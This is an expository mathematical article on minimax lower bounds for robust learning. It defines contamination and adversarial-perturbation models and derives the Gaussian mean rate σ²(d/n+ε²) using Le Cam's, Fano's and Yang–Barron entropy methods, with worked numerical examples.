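# Minimax lower bounds for robust learning: when the cost of complexity and the cost of robustness are both unavoidable

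## Worst-case risk and the ways data can be corrupted

A minimax lower bound is a level of error that every method of learning from data must reach or exceed on at least one problem in a given class, however fast the computer. The class might be, for instance, estimating the mean of a bell-shaped distribution from $n$ measurements. Researchers in statistics, information theory and machine learning prove such bounds to find out when a method is close to the best possible.

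Robust statistics, which goes back to a 1964 paper by Peter Huber, deals with data that are partly wrong. Kamath (2024), in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics*, lists several causes, including curators' errors, ill-fitting models and data poisoning, where an attacker plants bad examples in a training set. In machine learning, an attacker may also alter the inputs to the trained model, or people may use the model on a population unlike the one the training data came from.

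Lower bounds for these settings often have two terms. The first shrinks as the sample grows and is larger when there is more to learn. The second depends on the strength of the adversary, an imagined opponent who corrupts the data, and in some settings no amount of data reduces it. A guarantee against the worst adversary is useful even when there is no real opponent, because it also covers accidental corruption of the same size.

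### Risk, worst-case risk and minimax risk

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess. Write $X = (X_1, \dots, X_n)$ for the data, $\theta$ for the unknown quantity, $P_\theta$ for the distribution that produces the data when $\theta$ is the truth, and $\hat\theta(X)$ for the guess. The rule may be slow, it may toss coins, and it may use everything the statistician knows about the class of problems. A loss function $\ell(\hat\theta, \theta)$ puts a number on how bad a guess is; the squared distance $\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2$ is the usual choice for a vector. Since the data are random, so is the loss, and its average over all the samples that might have turned up is the risk:

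$$R(\hat\theta, \theta) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(\hat\theta(X), \theta)\big].$$

The trouble is that the risk depends on the truth. An estimator that ignores the data and always answers "3" has zero risk when $\theta$ is 3 and is useless otherwise. To compare methods one needs a single number for each, and the minimax approach takes the worst case: the supremum (the largest value, or the ceiling if no $\theta$ quite reaches it) of the risk over the whole class $\Theta$. The minimax risk is then the smallest worst-case risk that any estimator can guarantee. In the textbook by Polyanskiy and Wu (2023), *Information Theory*, it reads

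$$R^* = \inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(\hat\theta(X), \theta)\big],$$

where the infimum, the mirror image of the supremum, runs over all estimators. The statistician commits to a rule, and then the least convenient truth comes up.

The Bayesian approach averages the risk over a probability distribution on $\theta$ chosen in advance, and is often criticized because that choice is arbitrary. The minimax risk avoids the choice but is pessimistic, because a small part of $\Theta$ where estimation is hard can determine its value. The minimax criterion also doesn't always identify a single best method. In the standard Gaussian problem in three or more dimensions, the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the observed vector a little towards zero, has lower risk than the plain observation at every $\theta$, yet both have the same worst-case risk and are minimax.

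### What it takes to prove a bound, and what a rate is

Upper bounds on $R^*$ are easier to prove than lower bounds. The worst-case risk of any estimator is at least $R^*$, as Lafferty, Liu and Wasserman (2010) point out in *Minimax Theory*, so bounding the worst-case risk of one good estimator is enough. A lower bound has to cover every estimator, meaning every function from samples to guesses, and no one can check them one at a time. The proofs instead use the fact that if two or more different truths produce nearly the same data, every estimator must go wrong under at least one of them.

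In a few cases the two halves meet exactly. For $n$ clean observations of a $d$-dimensional Gaussian with variance $\sigma^2$ in each coordinate and unknown mean, the minimax squared error is $\sigma^2 d/n$ on the nose, and the sample average attains it. Usually one settles for less. If constants $c$ and $C$ exist, independent of the sample size, dimension and adversary, with

$$c\,\Psi \le R^* \le C\,\Psi,$$

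then the bounds match up to constants, $\Psi$ is the minimax rate, and the shorthand is $R^* \asymp \Psi$. One-sided versions are $a \lesssim b$ ($a$ is at most a constant times $b$) and $a \gtrsim b$.

A lower bound of $d/(100n)$ and an upper bound of $5d/n$ match up to constants, even though they differ by a factor of 500. A rate describes how the error scales, for example when the dimension doubles, but we can't use it to determine whether ten thousand examples are enough for a particular job. When constants are ignored, the sum of two terms and the larger of the two are the same rate, since $\max(a,b) \le a + b \le 2\max(a,b)$. Both forms appear in papers, and the maximum is usually written $a \vee b$.

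We can also express the risk as a sample complexity, the smallest $n$ that reaches a target accuracy $\alpha$. A risk of $\sigma^2 d/n$ corresponds to a sample complexity of $\sigma^2 d/\alpha$.

### Two measures of how different two distributions are

Since lower bounds depend on truths that the data can hardly separate, one needs a way to measure separation. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one event $A$:

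$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|.$$

Suppose one coin is fair and another lands heads 60% of the time. For a single toss, the probability of heads differs by 0.1 between the two coins, and no event has a larger difference, so the distance between their distributions is 0.1. This means that someone who may change one toss in ten can make the record of the fair coin look like the record of the 60% coin by changing tails to heads.

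The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how fast the evidence builds up. For outcomes $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)},$$

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous data. With $P$ the fair coin and $Q$ the 60% coin, and natural logarithms, this comes to $0.5\log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5\log(0.5/0.4) \approx 0.020$. It isn't symmetric in $P$ and $Q$, so it is not a distance in the strict sense. What makes it so handy is that it adds up over independent observations: a hundred tosses carry a hundred times as much, about 2.0. Total variation does nothing of the kind. For two tosses of these coins it creeps from 0.10 to 0.11, and it can never exceed 1. So KL divergence is the natural tool for counting how many examples a learner needs, and total variation for working out what an adversary can hide.

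### Corrupted training data

Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, illustrate contamination with a central office that adds up vote shares from many constituencies, a few of which have rigged their returns. Most of the sample is sound, but an unidentified fraction $\varepsilon$ is corrupted.

Huber's model, now called Huber contamination, is the simplest version. Each observation comes independently from the true distribution $P_\theta$ with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and from some arbitrary distribution $Q$ with probability $\varepsilon$. The adversary's only decision is the choice of $Q$, so the minimax risk gains a supremum over $Q$. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model*, write it as

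$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \sup_{Q}\ \mathbb{E}_{(1-\varepsilon)P_\theta + \varepsilon Q}\big[\ell(\hat\theta(X), \theta)\big].$$

The loss still compares the guess with the clean $\theta$. Only the data have changed.

Strong contamination gives the adversary far more. Nature first draws a clean sample $\tilde X$ of size $n$; the adversary looks at all of it and then replaces up to $\varepsilon n$ points with anything at all. In the version of Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, the adversary also knows the true parameter and the estimator that the statistician is going to use. Writing $\mathcal{C}$ for the corruption rule, the minimax risk is

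$$\inf_{\hat\theta}\ \sup_{\theta \in \Theta}\ \sup_{\mathcal{C}}\ \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\ell(\hat\theta(\mathcal{C}(\tilde X)), \theta)\big].$$

The extra supremum is outside the expectation, as in Huber's model, but it gives the adversary more power because $\mathcal{C}$ is a rule that can respond differently to every sample. Huber's adversary must choose a single $Q$ before the sample is drawn.

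A strong contamination adversary has two separate advantages over a Huber adversary, since it can see the data and delete points. Being able to delete reduces the $\varepsilon$ it needs. An adversary that can rewrite tosses needs $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to make a fair coin look like one that lands heads 60% of the time. A Huber adversary can only mix in extra heads, so it needs $\varepsilon = 0.2$, since $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6$. A third model lies between these two and lets the adversary shift the distribution by up to $\varepsilon$ in total variation before the sample is drawn. The survey *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) notes that this model is strictly stronger than Huber's. In classification, strong contamination is called nasty noise, and the adversary may alter both the inputs and their labels.

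Because the adversaries are ordered by strength, a lower bound against a weaker one also holds against a stronger one, and a method that works against the stronger one also works against the weaker. Huber's model does not fit this ordering exactly, because its number of outliers is random and can exceed $\varepsilon n$. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) shows that a strong adversary with a budget only slightly above $\varepsilon$ can still simulate Huber samples, except with negligible probability, when $n$ is large.

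A worse problem for the formula above is that, with tiny but positive probability, at least half of a Huber sample consists of outliers, and the adversary can then move any estimate arbitrarily far. If $\Theta$ is unbounded and the loss can grow without limit, Bateni and Dalalyan prove that the expected risk is infinite for every estimator, every $\varepsilon > 0$ and every $n$. This is an artefact of averaging, and the two standard remedies are to state the error bound with high probability instead of on average, or to cap the number of outliers, as strong contamination does by definition. The problem does not arise for a bounded loss, such as the squared total variation distance that Chen, Gao and Ren use for their general rate.

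### Perturbed inputs and shifted populations

Now leave the training data clean and let the adversary act later. Peng and Yang (2024), in *Minimax rates of convergence for nonparametric regression under adversarial attacks*, study regression, where the learner estimates an unknown function $f$ from noisy values of it. After training, somebody may nudge each input $x$ by a vector $\delta$ before it reaches the fitted function $\hat f$. Bad weather in front of a camera that reads traffic signs is one of their examples. If the nudge can have length at most $r$, the perturbation radius, the minimax risk over a class of functions $\mathcal{F}$ is

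$$\inf_{\hat f}\ \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{x}\ \sup_{\|\delta\| \le r} \big|f(x) - \hat f(x + \delta)\big|\Big].$$

Here the adversary's supremum sits inside the expectation, as part of the loss. The learner sees $x + \delta$ and has to answer for the value at $x$. (Peng and Yang allow more general sets of perturbations than a ball, and require $x+\delta$ to remain a legitimate input.)

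The last adversary changes the population. A hospital trains a classifier on its own patients, and another hospital with a different mix of patients uses it. Write $\mathrm{err}_Q(h)$ for the share of mistakes that a classifier $h$ makes on distribution $Q$. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*, define the robust risk of $h$ as its error on the worst distribution within a shift budget $\rho$ of the training distribution $P$:

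$$R_\rho(h; P) = \sup_{Q:\ D(Q \| P) \le \rho} \mathrm{err}_Q(h).$$

$D$ is a divergence from a family that has the KL divergence as a limiting case. When $\rho = 0$, the robust risk is the ordinary error rate. The adversary can reweight cases, making rare patients common, but cannot add kinds of patients that have zero probability under $P$.

A learner then tries to come close to the best classifier in some fixed class $\mathcal{H}$, judged by the same robust standard. In minimax form,

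$$\inf_{\hat h}\ \sup_{P}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[R_\rho(\hat h; P) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_\rho(h; P)\Big],$$

so the extra supremum is again inside the expectation, and it turns up twice, once for the learner and once for the benchmark. The subtraction is easy to overlook and it changes what the number means. Harm that even the best member of $\mathcal{H}$ would suffer cancels out, whereas in Peng and Yang's formula nothing cancels. Aigner-Horev and colleagues state their results as a sample complexity: the number of examples with which some learning rule brings this excess below $\alpha$ with a stated confidence, whatever $P$ may be.

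Where the supremum goes depends on when the attack happens. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks that happen before the statistician's decision from those that happen after it. Contamination happens before the decision, so the statistician can try to correct for it, whereas a distribution shift happens afterwards, so the statistician can only hedge in advance. Inputs are also perturbed after the decision.

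### The running example

One problem will serve to try out most of the ideas. The clean data are $n$ independent points from a Gaussian in $d$ dimensions with unknown mean $\mu$ and known variance $\sigma^2$ in every coordinate. An adversary corrupts a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them. The task is to estimate $\mu$, with squared distance as the loss. For $\varepsilon$ well below $1/2$ the minimax rate is

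$$R^* \asymp \sigma^2\left(\frac{d}{n} + \varepsilon^2\right).$$

Peng and Neykov prove this rate in expectation for strong contamination, as a special case of a formula that covers every $\varepsilon$ below $1/2$. "Well below" means below by any fixed margin, so $\varepsilon \le 3/8$ is enough. Both terms grow as $\varepsilon$ approaches $1/2$, the breakdown point. For Huber contamination with $\sigma = 1$, Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) had already proved the same rate in probability in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, with an upper bound for $\varepsilon$ below $1/5$. The strong adversary's extra powers therefore increase the error by at most a constant factor in this problem.

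The complexity term, $\sigma^2 d/n$, is the risk on clean data. It grows with the number of coordinates to learn and vanishes as $n$ grows. The robustness term, $\sigma^2\varepsilon^2$, is zero when there is no adversary. It does not depend on $n$, so it is also an error floor. With $\sigma = 1$, $d = 100$, $n = 10{,}000$ and 5% corruption, the complexity term is 0.01 and the robustness term is 0.0025. With a million points, the complexity term falls to 0.0001 and the robustness term stays at 0.0025. Kamath describes the same split for distance instead of squared distance, $\sqrt{d/n} + \varepsilon$, and calls the second part the "cost of contamination". This pattern recurs for many robust estimators.

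The sample average has no worst-case guarantee, because a single corrupted point can move it arbitrarily far. Taking the median of each coordinate separately fixes that, but Chen and colleagues show that its worst-case squared error is of order $\sigma^2 d(1/n + \varepsilon^2)$. In the example, the part due to corruption is then 0.25 instead of 0.0025. Tukey's median, the point that lies deepest in the data when viewed from every direction, removes the extra factor of $d$ from the corruption term and attains the rate above.

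## Two hypotheses and many hypotheses: Le Cam's and Fano's methods

The complexity term $\sigma^2 d/n$ in the running example comes from a lower bound proved for clean data. It also applies to corrupted data, because the adversary may leave the sample unchanged. The proof reduces estimation to guessing which of a finite set of distributions produced the data. The version with two distributions goes back to Lucien Le Cam, and the version with many uses an inequality that Robert Fano derived in the early 1950s for communication over noisy channels.

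### From estimating to guessing

Let $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_M$ be candidates from the class, every two of them at least $2s$ apart. Let $J$ be drawn uniformly from $\{1, \dots, M\}$, and let the data be generated from $P_{\theta_J}$. The statistician knows the candidates but not $J$. She computes her estimate from the data and takes $\hat J$ to be the index of the candidate closest to it.

If the estimate is less than $s$ away from $\theta_J$, the triangle inequality puts every other candidate more than $s$ away, so $\hat J = J$. A wrong guess therefore means that the estimator missed by at least $s$ and suffered a squared loss of at least $s^2$. This gives

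$$\sup_{\theta\in\Theta} \mathbb{E}_\theta\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\ \ge\ \frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M \mathbb{E}_{\theta_j}\|\hat\theta-\theta_j\|^2\ \ge\ s^2\,\mathbb{P}(\hat J\neq J).$$

The first inequality holds because a maximum is at least as large as an average. The random index is used only in the proof. As Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, the original problem doesn't assume that the truth is random.

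So if every rule for guessing $J$ from the data is wrong with probability at least $p$, the minimax risk is at least $s^2 p$. To bound the risk of every estimator from below, we therefore only need to bound how well any rule can tell $M$ known distributions apart.

The quality of the bound depends on the choice of candidates. When candidates are farther apart, a wrong guess causes a larger error, but the data also make the candidates easier to tell apart, so wrong guesses become rare. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, call the choice "somewhat of an art". They describe three usual approaches: writing down an explicit set, proving by a probabilistic argument that a good set exists, or packing as many candidates as will fit into the whole space.

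### Two candidates

With two candidates, the best possible guess has an exact formula. Write $P_0^n$ and $P_1^n$ for the distributions of the whole sample under $\theta_0$ and $\theta_1$, and suppose a test answers "1" whenever the data fall in some event $A$. Its probability of error is

$$\tfrac12 P_0^n(A)+\tfrac12\big(1-P_1^n(A)\big)=\tfrac12-\tfrac12\big(P_1^n(A)-P_0^n(A)\big)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0^n,P_1^n)\big),$$

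since no event can separate the two distributions by more than their total variation distance. If the candidates are a distance $\Delta = 2s$ apart, the reduction gives Le Cam's two-point bound:

$$R^*\ \ge\ \frac{\Delta^2}{8}\Big(1-\mathrm{TV}(P_0^n,P_1^n)\Big).$$

We can apply this to the mean of a one-dimensional Gaussian with known variance $\sigma^2$, taking 0 and $\Delta$ as the candidates. The sample average is a sufficient statistic for the mean and has standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$, so the two distributions overlap heavily when $\Delta$ is of that order. With $\Delta=\sigma/\sqrt n$, the total variation distance is 0.38 and the bound is $0.077\,\sigma^2/n$. The bound is largest at $\Delta\approx 2.4\,\sigma/\sqrt n$, where the distance is 0.77 and the bound is about $0.166\,\sigma^2/n$. The true minimax risk is $\sigma^2/n$, so the two-point bound has the correct rate but is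 too small by a factor of about six.

The Gaussian is a lucky case, because we can compute the total variation distance of a whole sample directly. Usually we can't, and the way round is to compute the KL divergence for one observation, multiply by $n$, and convert. One conversion is Pinsker's inequality, $\mathrm{TV}\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, which says nothing useful once the KL divergence reaches 2. Another is a bound that Rogers (2018) proves in *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds*: on one of the two hypotheses, every test errs with probability at least

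$$\tfrac14\,e^{-n\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P_1)}.$$

This stays positive however large the divergence is. For the Gaussian mean it leads to $\sigma^2/(8e\,n)\approx 0.046\,\sigma^2/n$, a little weaker than the direct calculation.

The same inequality gives a lower bound on the sample size. The fair coin and the 60% coin from earlier have a KL divergence of 0.0204 per toss, so a test that errs at most 1% of the time on either coin needs $n$ large enough that $\tfrac14 e^{-0.0204n}\le 0.01$. This means at least 158 tosses, though the number actually required is around 530.

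Le Cam's method also allows a mixture of several candidates in place of each single point. Oechtering, in *Infotheory for Statistics and Learning*, uses such mixtures to improve the constant in the lower bound for estimating a Gaussian mean.

### Why two points miss the dimension

Now let the mean have $d$ coordinates. For two candidates $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$, the KL divergence of the sample is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_0^n\|P_1^n)=\frac{n\,\|\mu_0-\mu_1\|^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

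and $d$ appears nowhere in it. Draw the line through the two candidates. In every direction at right angles to it, the data have the same distribution under both, so the statistician can throw those directions away and is left with a one-dimensional problem. The two-point bound is again at most $0.166\,\sigma^2/n$, for any choice of points.

In the running example, with $\sigma=1$, $d=100$ and $n=10{,}000$, that is 0.000017, when the true risk is 0.01. The bound is off by a factor of 600, and the factor grows in proportion to $d$. There's nothing wrong with the argument: someone who knows that the mean is one of two given vectors really does face an easy problem. What makes the full problem hard is that the mean could lie in any of a hundred directions, and it takes many candidates to represent that. (Two points are enough for the error floor, where an adversary does the hiding.)

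### Fano's inequality

With many candidates we need a way to say how much the data reveal about $J$. The entropy of a random index, $\sum_j p_j\log(1/p_j)$, measures how uncertain it is, and for $M$ equally likely values it equals $\log M$. The mutual information $I(J;X)$ is the amount by which seeing the data $X$ reduces this uncertainty on average. Fano's inequality says that for any guess $\hat J$ computed from $X$,

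$$\mathbb{P}(\hat J\ne J)\ \ge\ 1-\frac{I(J;X)+\log 2}{\log M}.$$

The proof bounds the uncertainty about $J$ that remains once $\hat J$ is known. Whether the guess is right is a yes-or-no question, so its answer has entropy at most $\log 2$. If the guess is wrong, which happens with probability $p_e$, at most $M-1$ values remain, with entropy below $\log M$. The remaining uncertainty is therefore at most $\log 2+p_e\log M$. The uncertainty at the start was $\log M$, so $\hat J$ removes at least $(1-p_e)\log M-\log 2$ of it. But $\hat J$ is computed from $X$, and processing data cannot add information, so $\hat J$ removes at most $I(J;X)$. Combining these two bounds and solving for $p_e$ completes the proof.

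Scarlett and Cevher illustrate the inequality with $n$ yes-or-no observations, which carry at most $n\log 2$ of information, whatever their distribution. Identifying one of a million hypotheses with an error probability of 10% therefore takes at least 17 observations. They also point out that the inequality is trivial for $M=2$, because the right-hand side is never positive. For two hypotheses, one needs Le Cam's bound or the sharper version of Fano's inequality that keeps the exact entropy of the first question.

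Computing the mutual information exactly is usually hopeless, but it has convenient upper bounds. It equals the average KL divergence from the $P_j^n$ to their equal mixture, and from this it follows that

$$I(J;X)\ \le\ \frac{n}{M^2}\sum_{i,j}\mathrm{KL}(P_i\|P_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad I(J;X)\ \le\ \max_j\ \mathrm{KL}(P_j^n\|Q)$$

for independent observations and any single distribution $Q$ that one cares to pick. The method is then a recipe:

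1. Find a packing, a set of $M$ candidates with every two at least $2s$ apart.
2. Bound the information by $n$ times the average pairwise KL divergence, or by the largest one if that is easier.
3. Shrink or stretch the whole packing until the information plus $\log 2$ is at most half of $\log M$.

Every guess is then wrong with probability at least one half, so $R^*\ge s^2/2$. Limiting the information to half of $\log M$ in the third step is close to the best choice. If KL divergence behaves like squared distance and the information is a fraction $x$ of $\log M$, then $s^2$ is proportional to $x$ and the error probability is about $1-x$. The lower bound is therefore roughly proportional to $x(1-x)$, which is largest at $x=1/2$.

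### The running example in full

The candidates for the Gaussian mean are corners of a small cube, $\mu_v=a\,v$, where $v$ is a string of $d$ zeros and ones and the side length $a$ is chosen later. We use only some of the $2^d$ corners, because neighbouring corners differ in only one coordinate and are too close. The Gilbert–Varshamov bound from coding theory guarantees a subset of at least $e^{d/8}$ strings, any two of which differ in at least $d/4$ places.

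We can construct such a set greedily. We pick any string, remove all strings that differ from it in fewer than $d/4$ coordinates, pick any remaining string, and repeat. Each step removes at most $2^{0.812d}$ of the $2^d$ strings, so the process lasts at least $2^{0.188d}$ steps, which is more than $e^{d/8}$. For $d=100$, this gives more than 268,000 candidates that differ pairwise in at least 25 coordinates.

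Now follow the recipe.

- **Separation.** The squared distance between two candidates is $a^2$ times the number of places where they differ, so it is at least $a^2d/4$. This is $(2s)^2$, hence $s^2=a^2d/16$.
- **Information.** Two strings differ in at most $d$ places, so the KL divergence of the sample is at most $na^2d/(2\sigma^2)$ for any pair.
- **Scale.** Half of $\log M$ is at least $d/16$. Setting $a^2=\sigma^2/(10n)$ keeps the information below $d/20$, and $d/20+\log 2\le d/16$ as soon as $d\ge 56$.

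The result is

$$R^*\ \ge\ \frac{s^2}{2}=\frac{a^2d}{32}=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{320\,n}.$$

For smaller $d$, the two-point bound gives the same rate with a slightly smaller constant, since $0.166\,\sigma^2/n$ is at least $\sigma^2d/(332\,n)$ when $d\le 55$. So a lower bound of order $\sigma^2d/n$ holds in every dimension.

With $d=100$, $n=10{,}000$ and $\sigma=1$, the proved bound is 0.000031, while the true risk is 0.01, more than 300 times larger. At $d=100$, using thousands of candidates gives less than twice the bound from two points. We can easily close some of the gap by comparing each candidate with the Gaussian centred at the middle of the cube instead of with the other candidates. This is the second of the two information bounds with a well-chosen $Q$. Every corner is half a diagonal away from the middle, so the bound on the information drops by a factor of four. The cube can then be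 twice as wide, and the risk bound becomes $\sigma^2d/(80n)$.

| Argument | Lower bound on $R^*$ | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Two points | $0.166\,\sigma^2/n$ | 0.000017 |
| Fano, pairwise KL divergence | $\sigma^2d/(320n)$ | 0.000031 |
| Fano, KL divergence to the middle | $\sigma^2d/(80n)$ | 0.000125 |
| True minimax risk | $\sigma^2d/n$ | 0.01 |

The better of the two Fano bounds shows that bringing the risk down to 0.01 takes at least 125 points, though it actually takes 10,000. The argument is valuable because of how the bound scales with $d$. At $d=10{,}000$, even the weaker Fano bound is nearly 190 times the two-point bound.

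For this particular problem another argument finds the exact value. Give each coordinate of the mean an independent Gaussian prior with variance $\tau^2$. The smallest average risk under that prior is $d/(n/\sigma^2+1/\tau^2)$, which no estimator can beat in the worst case either, and it tends to $\sigma^2d/n$ as $\tau$ grows. Few problems have such a convenient prior. Fano's method needs only a packing and a bound on KL divergence, which is why people put up with its constants. (Assouad's method, which asks one yes-or-no question per coordinate, does without the packing.)

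### Local packings and local entropy

The candidates above all have to lie close together. If we had spread them over a region of fixed size, the pairwise KL divergences would have grown in proportion to $n$, we could have identified $J$ almost perfectly from the data, and Fano's inequality would have given only a trivial bound. A set of candidates inside a small ball is called a local packing.

One can run the argument for any class by asking how many candidates a ball holds. Let $M_{\mathrm{loc}}(t)$ be the largest number of members of the class that lie within distance $t$ of one member and at least $t/2$ from each other. Its logarithm is the local entropy at radius $t$. Suppose, as in the Gaussian problem, that the KL divergence per observation is the squared distance divided by $2\sigma^2$. Comparing each candidate with the centre of the ball bounds the information by $nt^2/(2\sigma^2)$.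 The separation is $2s=t/2$, so

$$\frac{nt^2}{2\sigma^2}+\log2\ \le\ \tfrac12\log M_{\mathrm{loc}}(t)\qquad\text{implies}\qquad R^*\ \ge\ \frac{t^2}{32}.$$

We want the largest radius that satisfies the condition. Up to constants it solves the fixed-point equation

$$\frac{n\,t^2}{\sigma^2}=\log M_{\mathrm{loc}}(t),$$

and the lower bound on the risk is of order $t^2$. On the left is roughly what $n$ observations can reveal about a ball of radius $t$, and on the right is what the statistician would have to learn to locate the truth within it.

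In $d$-dimensional space, comparing volumes shows that $M_{\mathrm{loc}}(t)$ lies between $2^d$ and $5^d$ at every radius. The local entropy is therefore of order $d$, and the equation becomes $nt^2/\sigma^2\asymp d$, which gives $t^2\asymp\sigma^2d/n$. At $d=100$ the constant is about $1/47$, somewhat better than the cube's.

Le Cam introduced local entropy conditions of this kind in 1973, and Lucien Birgé and others developed them further. According to Yang and Barron's *Information-Theoretic Determination of Minimax Rates of Convergence* (1999), such conditions give optimal rates in both finite and infinite dimensions. This is why the report can use a "complexity term", which measures how many distinguishable possibilities the class contains near one of its members.

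### Counting over the whole class

The drawback of a local packing is that it has to be found. Yang and Barron explain that before 1999 researchers did this case by case, usually with hypercube constructions like the one above. Approximation theorists had already worked out the global entropy of many classes of functions. Global entropy is the logarithm of the number of balls of radius $t$ needed to cover the whole class, or of the largest number of members that are all at least $t$ apart (the two counts agree up to constant factors in $t$). Yang and Barron showed how to use this global entropy directly.

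Their key step is a better bound on the mutual information. Suppose that $N$ distributions $Q_1,\dots,Q_N$ cover the class, in the sense that each member has KL divergence at most $t^2$ from one of them. Let $Q$ be the equal mixture of the $n$-sample versions of these distributions. The mixture gives every possible data set at least $1/N$ of the probability that any one $Q_k^n$ gives it. The KL divergence from a sample distribution $P^n$ to $Q$ is therefore at most $\log N$ more than its divergence to the nearest $Q_k^n$, and so

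$$I(J;X)\ \le\ \log N+n\,t^2.$$

The sample's information about the truth is at most $\log N(t)+nt^2$. The first term accounts for identifying the ball that contains the truth, and the second bounds what the sample can add inside that ball. If $t_n$ makes the two terms equal, so that $n\,t_n^2=\log N(t_n)$, the information is at most $2nt_n^2$. Let $u$ be the separation at which a packing of the whole class satisfies $\log M(u)=4nt_n^2+2\log2$, so that half of its log-size equals this bound plus $\log 2$. Then, by Yang and Barron's theorem, the minimax squared risk is at least $u^2/8$.

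The strength of this bound depends on how far $u$ falls below $t_n$. In a rich class, where the entropy grows like a power of $1/t$, quadrupling the entropy shrinks the radius by only a constant factor, so $u\asymp t_n$. Yang and Barron prove that in this case $t_n^2$ is the minimax rate for several kinds of density estimation and for regression with Gaussian noise.

The approach gives too weak a bound for the mean of a Gaussian. The global entropy of a unit cube, for example, is about $d\log(1/t)$. To quadruple it, one must replace $t$ by $t^4$, so the proved bound is roughly the fourth power of the right rate. Finite-dimensional problems therefore still need the local version.

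### Learning a smooth function

Regression with a smooth target is the standard use of the global version. The learner sees $Y_i=f(X_i)+\text{Gaussian noise}$ at $n$ random points $X_i$ in the $d$-dimensional unit cube. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate $\hat f$ and $f$, averaged over the input distribution. The function $f$ has smoothness $\beta$, meaning roughly that its derivatives up to order $\beta$ are bounded; a Hölder condition extends the definition to fractional $\beta$.

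The global entropy of this class is of order $t^{-d/\beta}$. Setting $nt^2\asymp t^{-d/\beta}$ and solving gives

$$R^*\ \asymp\ n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}}.$$

Jiao and colleagues reach the same lower bound with an explicit construction. It divides the cube into $m^d$ cells, each of which either contains a small bump or is left flat. Taking a derivative of a bump of width $1/m$ multiplies its size by about $m$, so the bumps can only be about $m^{-\beta}$ high if derivatives up to order $\beta$ are to stay bounded. Choosing the on-off patterns by the Gilbert–Varshamov bound gives a packing with $\log M\asymp m^d$. Any two patterns in the packing differ in a constant fraction of the cells, so their squared distance and the KL divergence per observation are both of order $m^{-2\beta}$. The information stays below half of $\log M$ as long as $n\,m^{-2\beta}\lesssim m^d$. The coarsest grid that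 satisfies this has $m\asymp n^{1/(2\beta+d)}$, and the resulting bound $m^{-2\beta}$ is the rate above.

In one dimension with $\beta=2$ the rate is $n^{-4/5}$, not much worse than the $1/n$ of mean estimation. With $d=100$ and $\beta=2$ it is $n^{-1/26}$. Halving the error then takes $2^{26}$ (about 67 million) times as much data, compared with twice as much for the Gaussian mean. So a complexity term can vanish in the limit and still barely decrease at practical sample sizes.

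The bound holds for every estimator, including neural networks of any architecture. Jiao and colleagues use it this way in their November 2026 review, where they compare it with upper bounds for trained networks. They find that one analysis attains the same exponent up to logarithmic factors, but caution that the upper bound assumes bounded noise and the lower bound assumes Gaussian noise, so the matching exponents are for different problems.

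### Where Fano's method loses

A first source of slack is Fano's inequality itself. If the information is a fraction $x$ of $\log M$, the inequality guarantees an error probability of at least about $1-x$. Venkataramanan and Johnson (2017), in *A strong converse bound for multiple hypothesis testing*, show that in many problems the error probability tends to 1 instead. They replace the $M$-way test with a binary test of whether the data and the parameter were drawn jointly or independently, and bound the error using Rényi divergences, which include KL divergence as a limiting case. Fano's inequality follows from their theorem.

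Their method raises an earlier lower bound by a factor of nearly 8 in compressed sensing, where the task is to recover a vector with few non-zero entries from a limited number of linear measurements. For the Gaussian packing above, it would let the information approach $\log M$ while a wrong guess remains almost certain. This would improve the constant about fourfold when $d$ is large. The rate would not change, and the bound would still be below the true minimax risk, because the packing is the same.

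Venkataramanan and Johnson list other variants: a sharper but less transparent inequality by Birgé, a version by Adityanand Guntuboyina for a wide family of divergences, and one by Igal Sason and Sergio Verdú based on a generalized entropy. Scarlett and Cevher describe a version for approximate recovery, in which a guess counts as wrong only if it lands far from the true candidate. This gives more freedom in choosing the candidates, which no longer all have to be far apart.

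A poor choice of candidates can weaken a lower bound more than the inequality does. Jiao and colleagues apply the bump construction, which uses many candidates, to a differential equation whose solution the learner must recover from noisy values of the right-hand side. If the solution has smoothness 3 and the problem is one-dimensional, the resulting lower bound is of order $n^{-4/3}$. Two candidates that differ in a single parameter give a lower bound of order $n^{-1}$, which is larger and therefore stronger.

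A loose bound on the information can also lose the factor of $d$. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) gives a variant for many hypotheses based on Pinsker's inequality. It is useful when the KL divergences are easier to compute with their arguments in the opposite order, but it generally loses a factor of $\log M$. In the running example $\log M$ is proportional to $d$, so this variant would give only the two-point rate $\sigma^2/n$.

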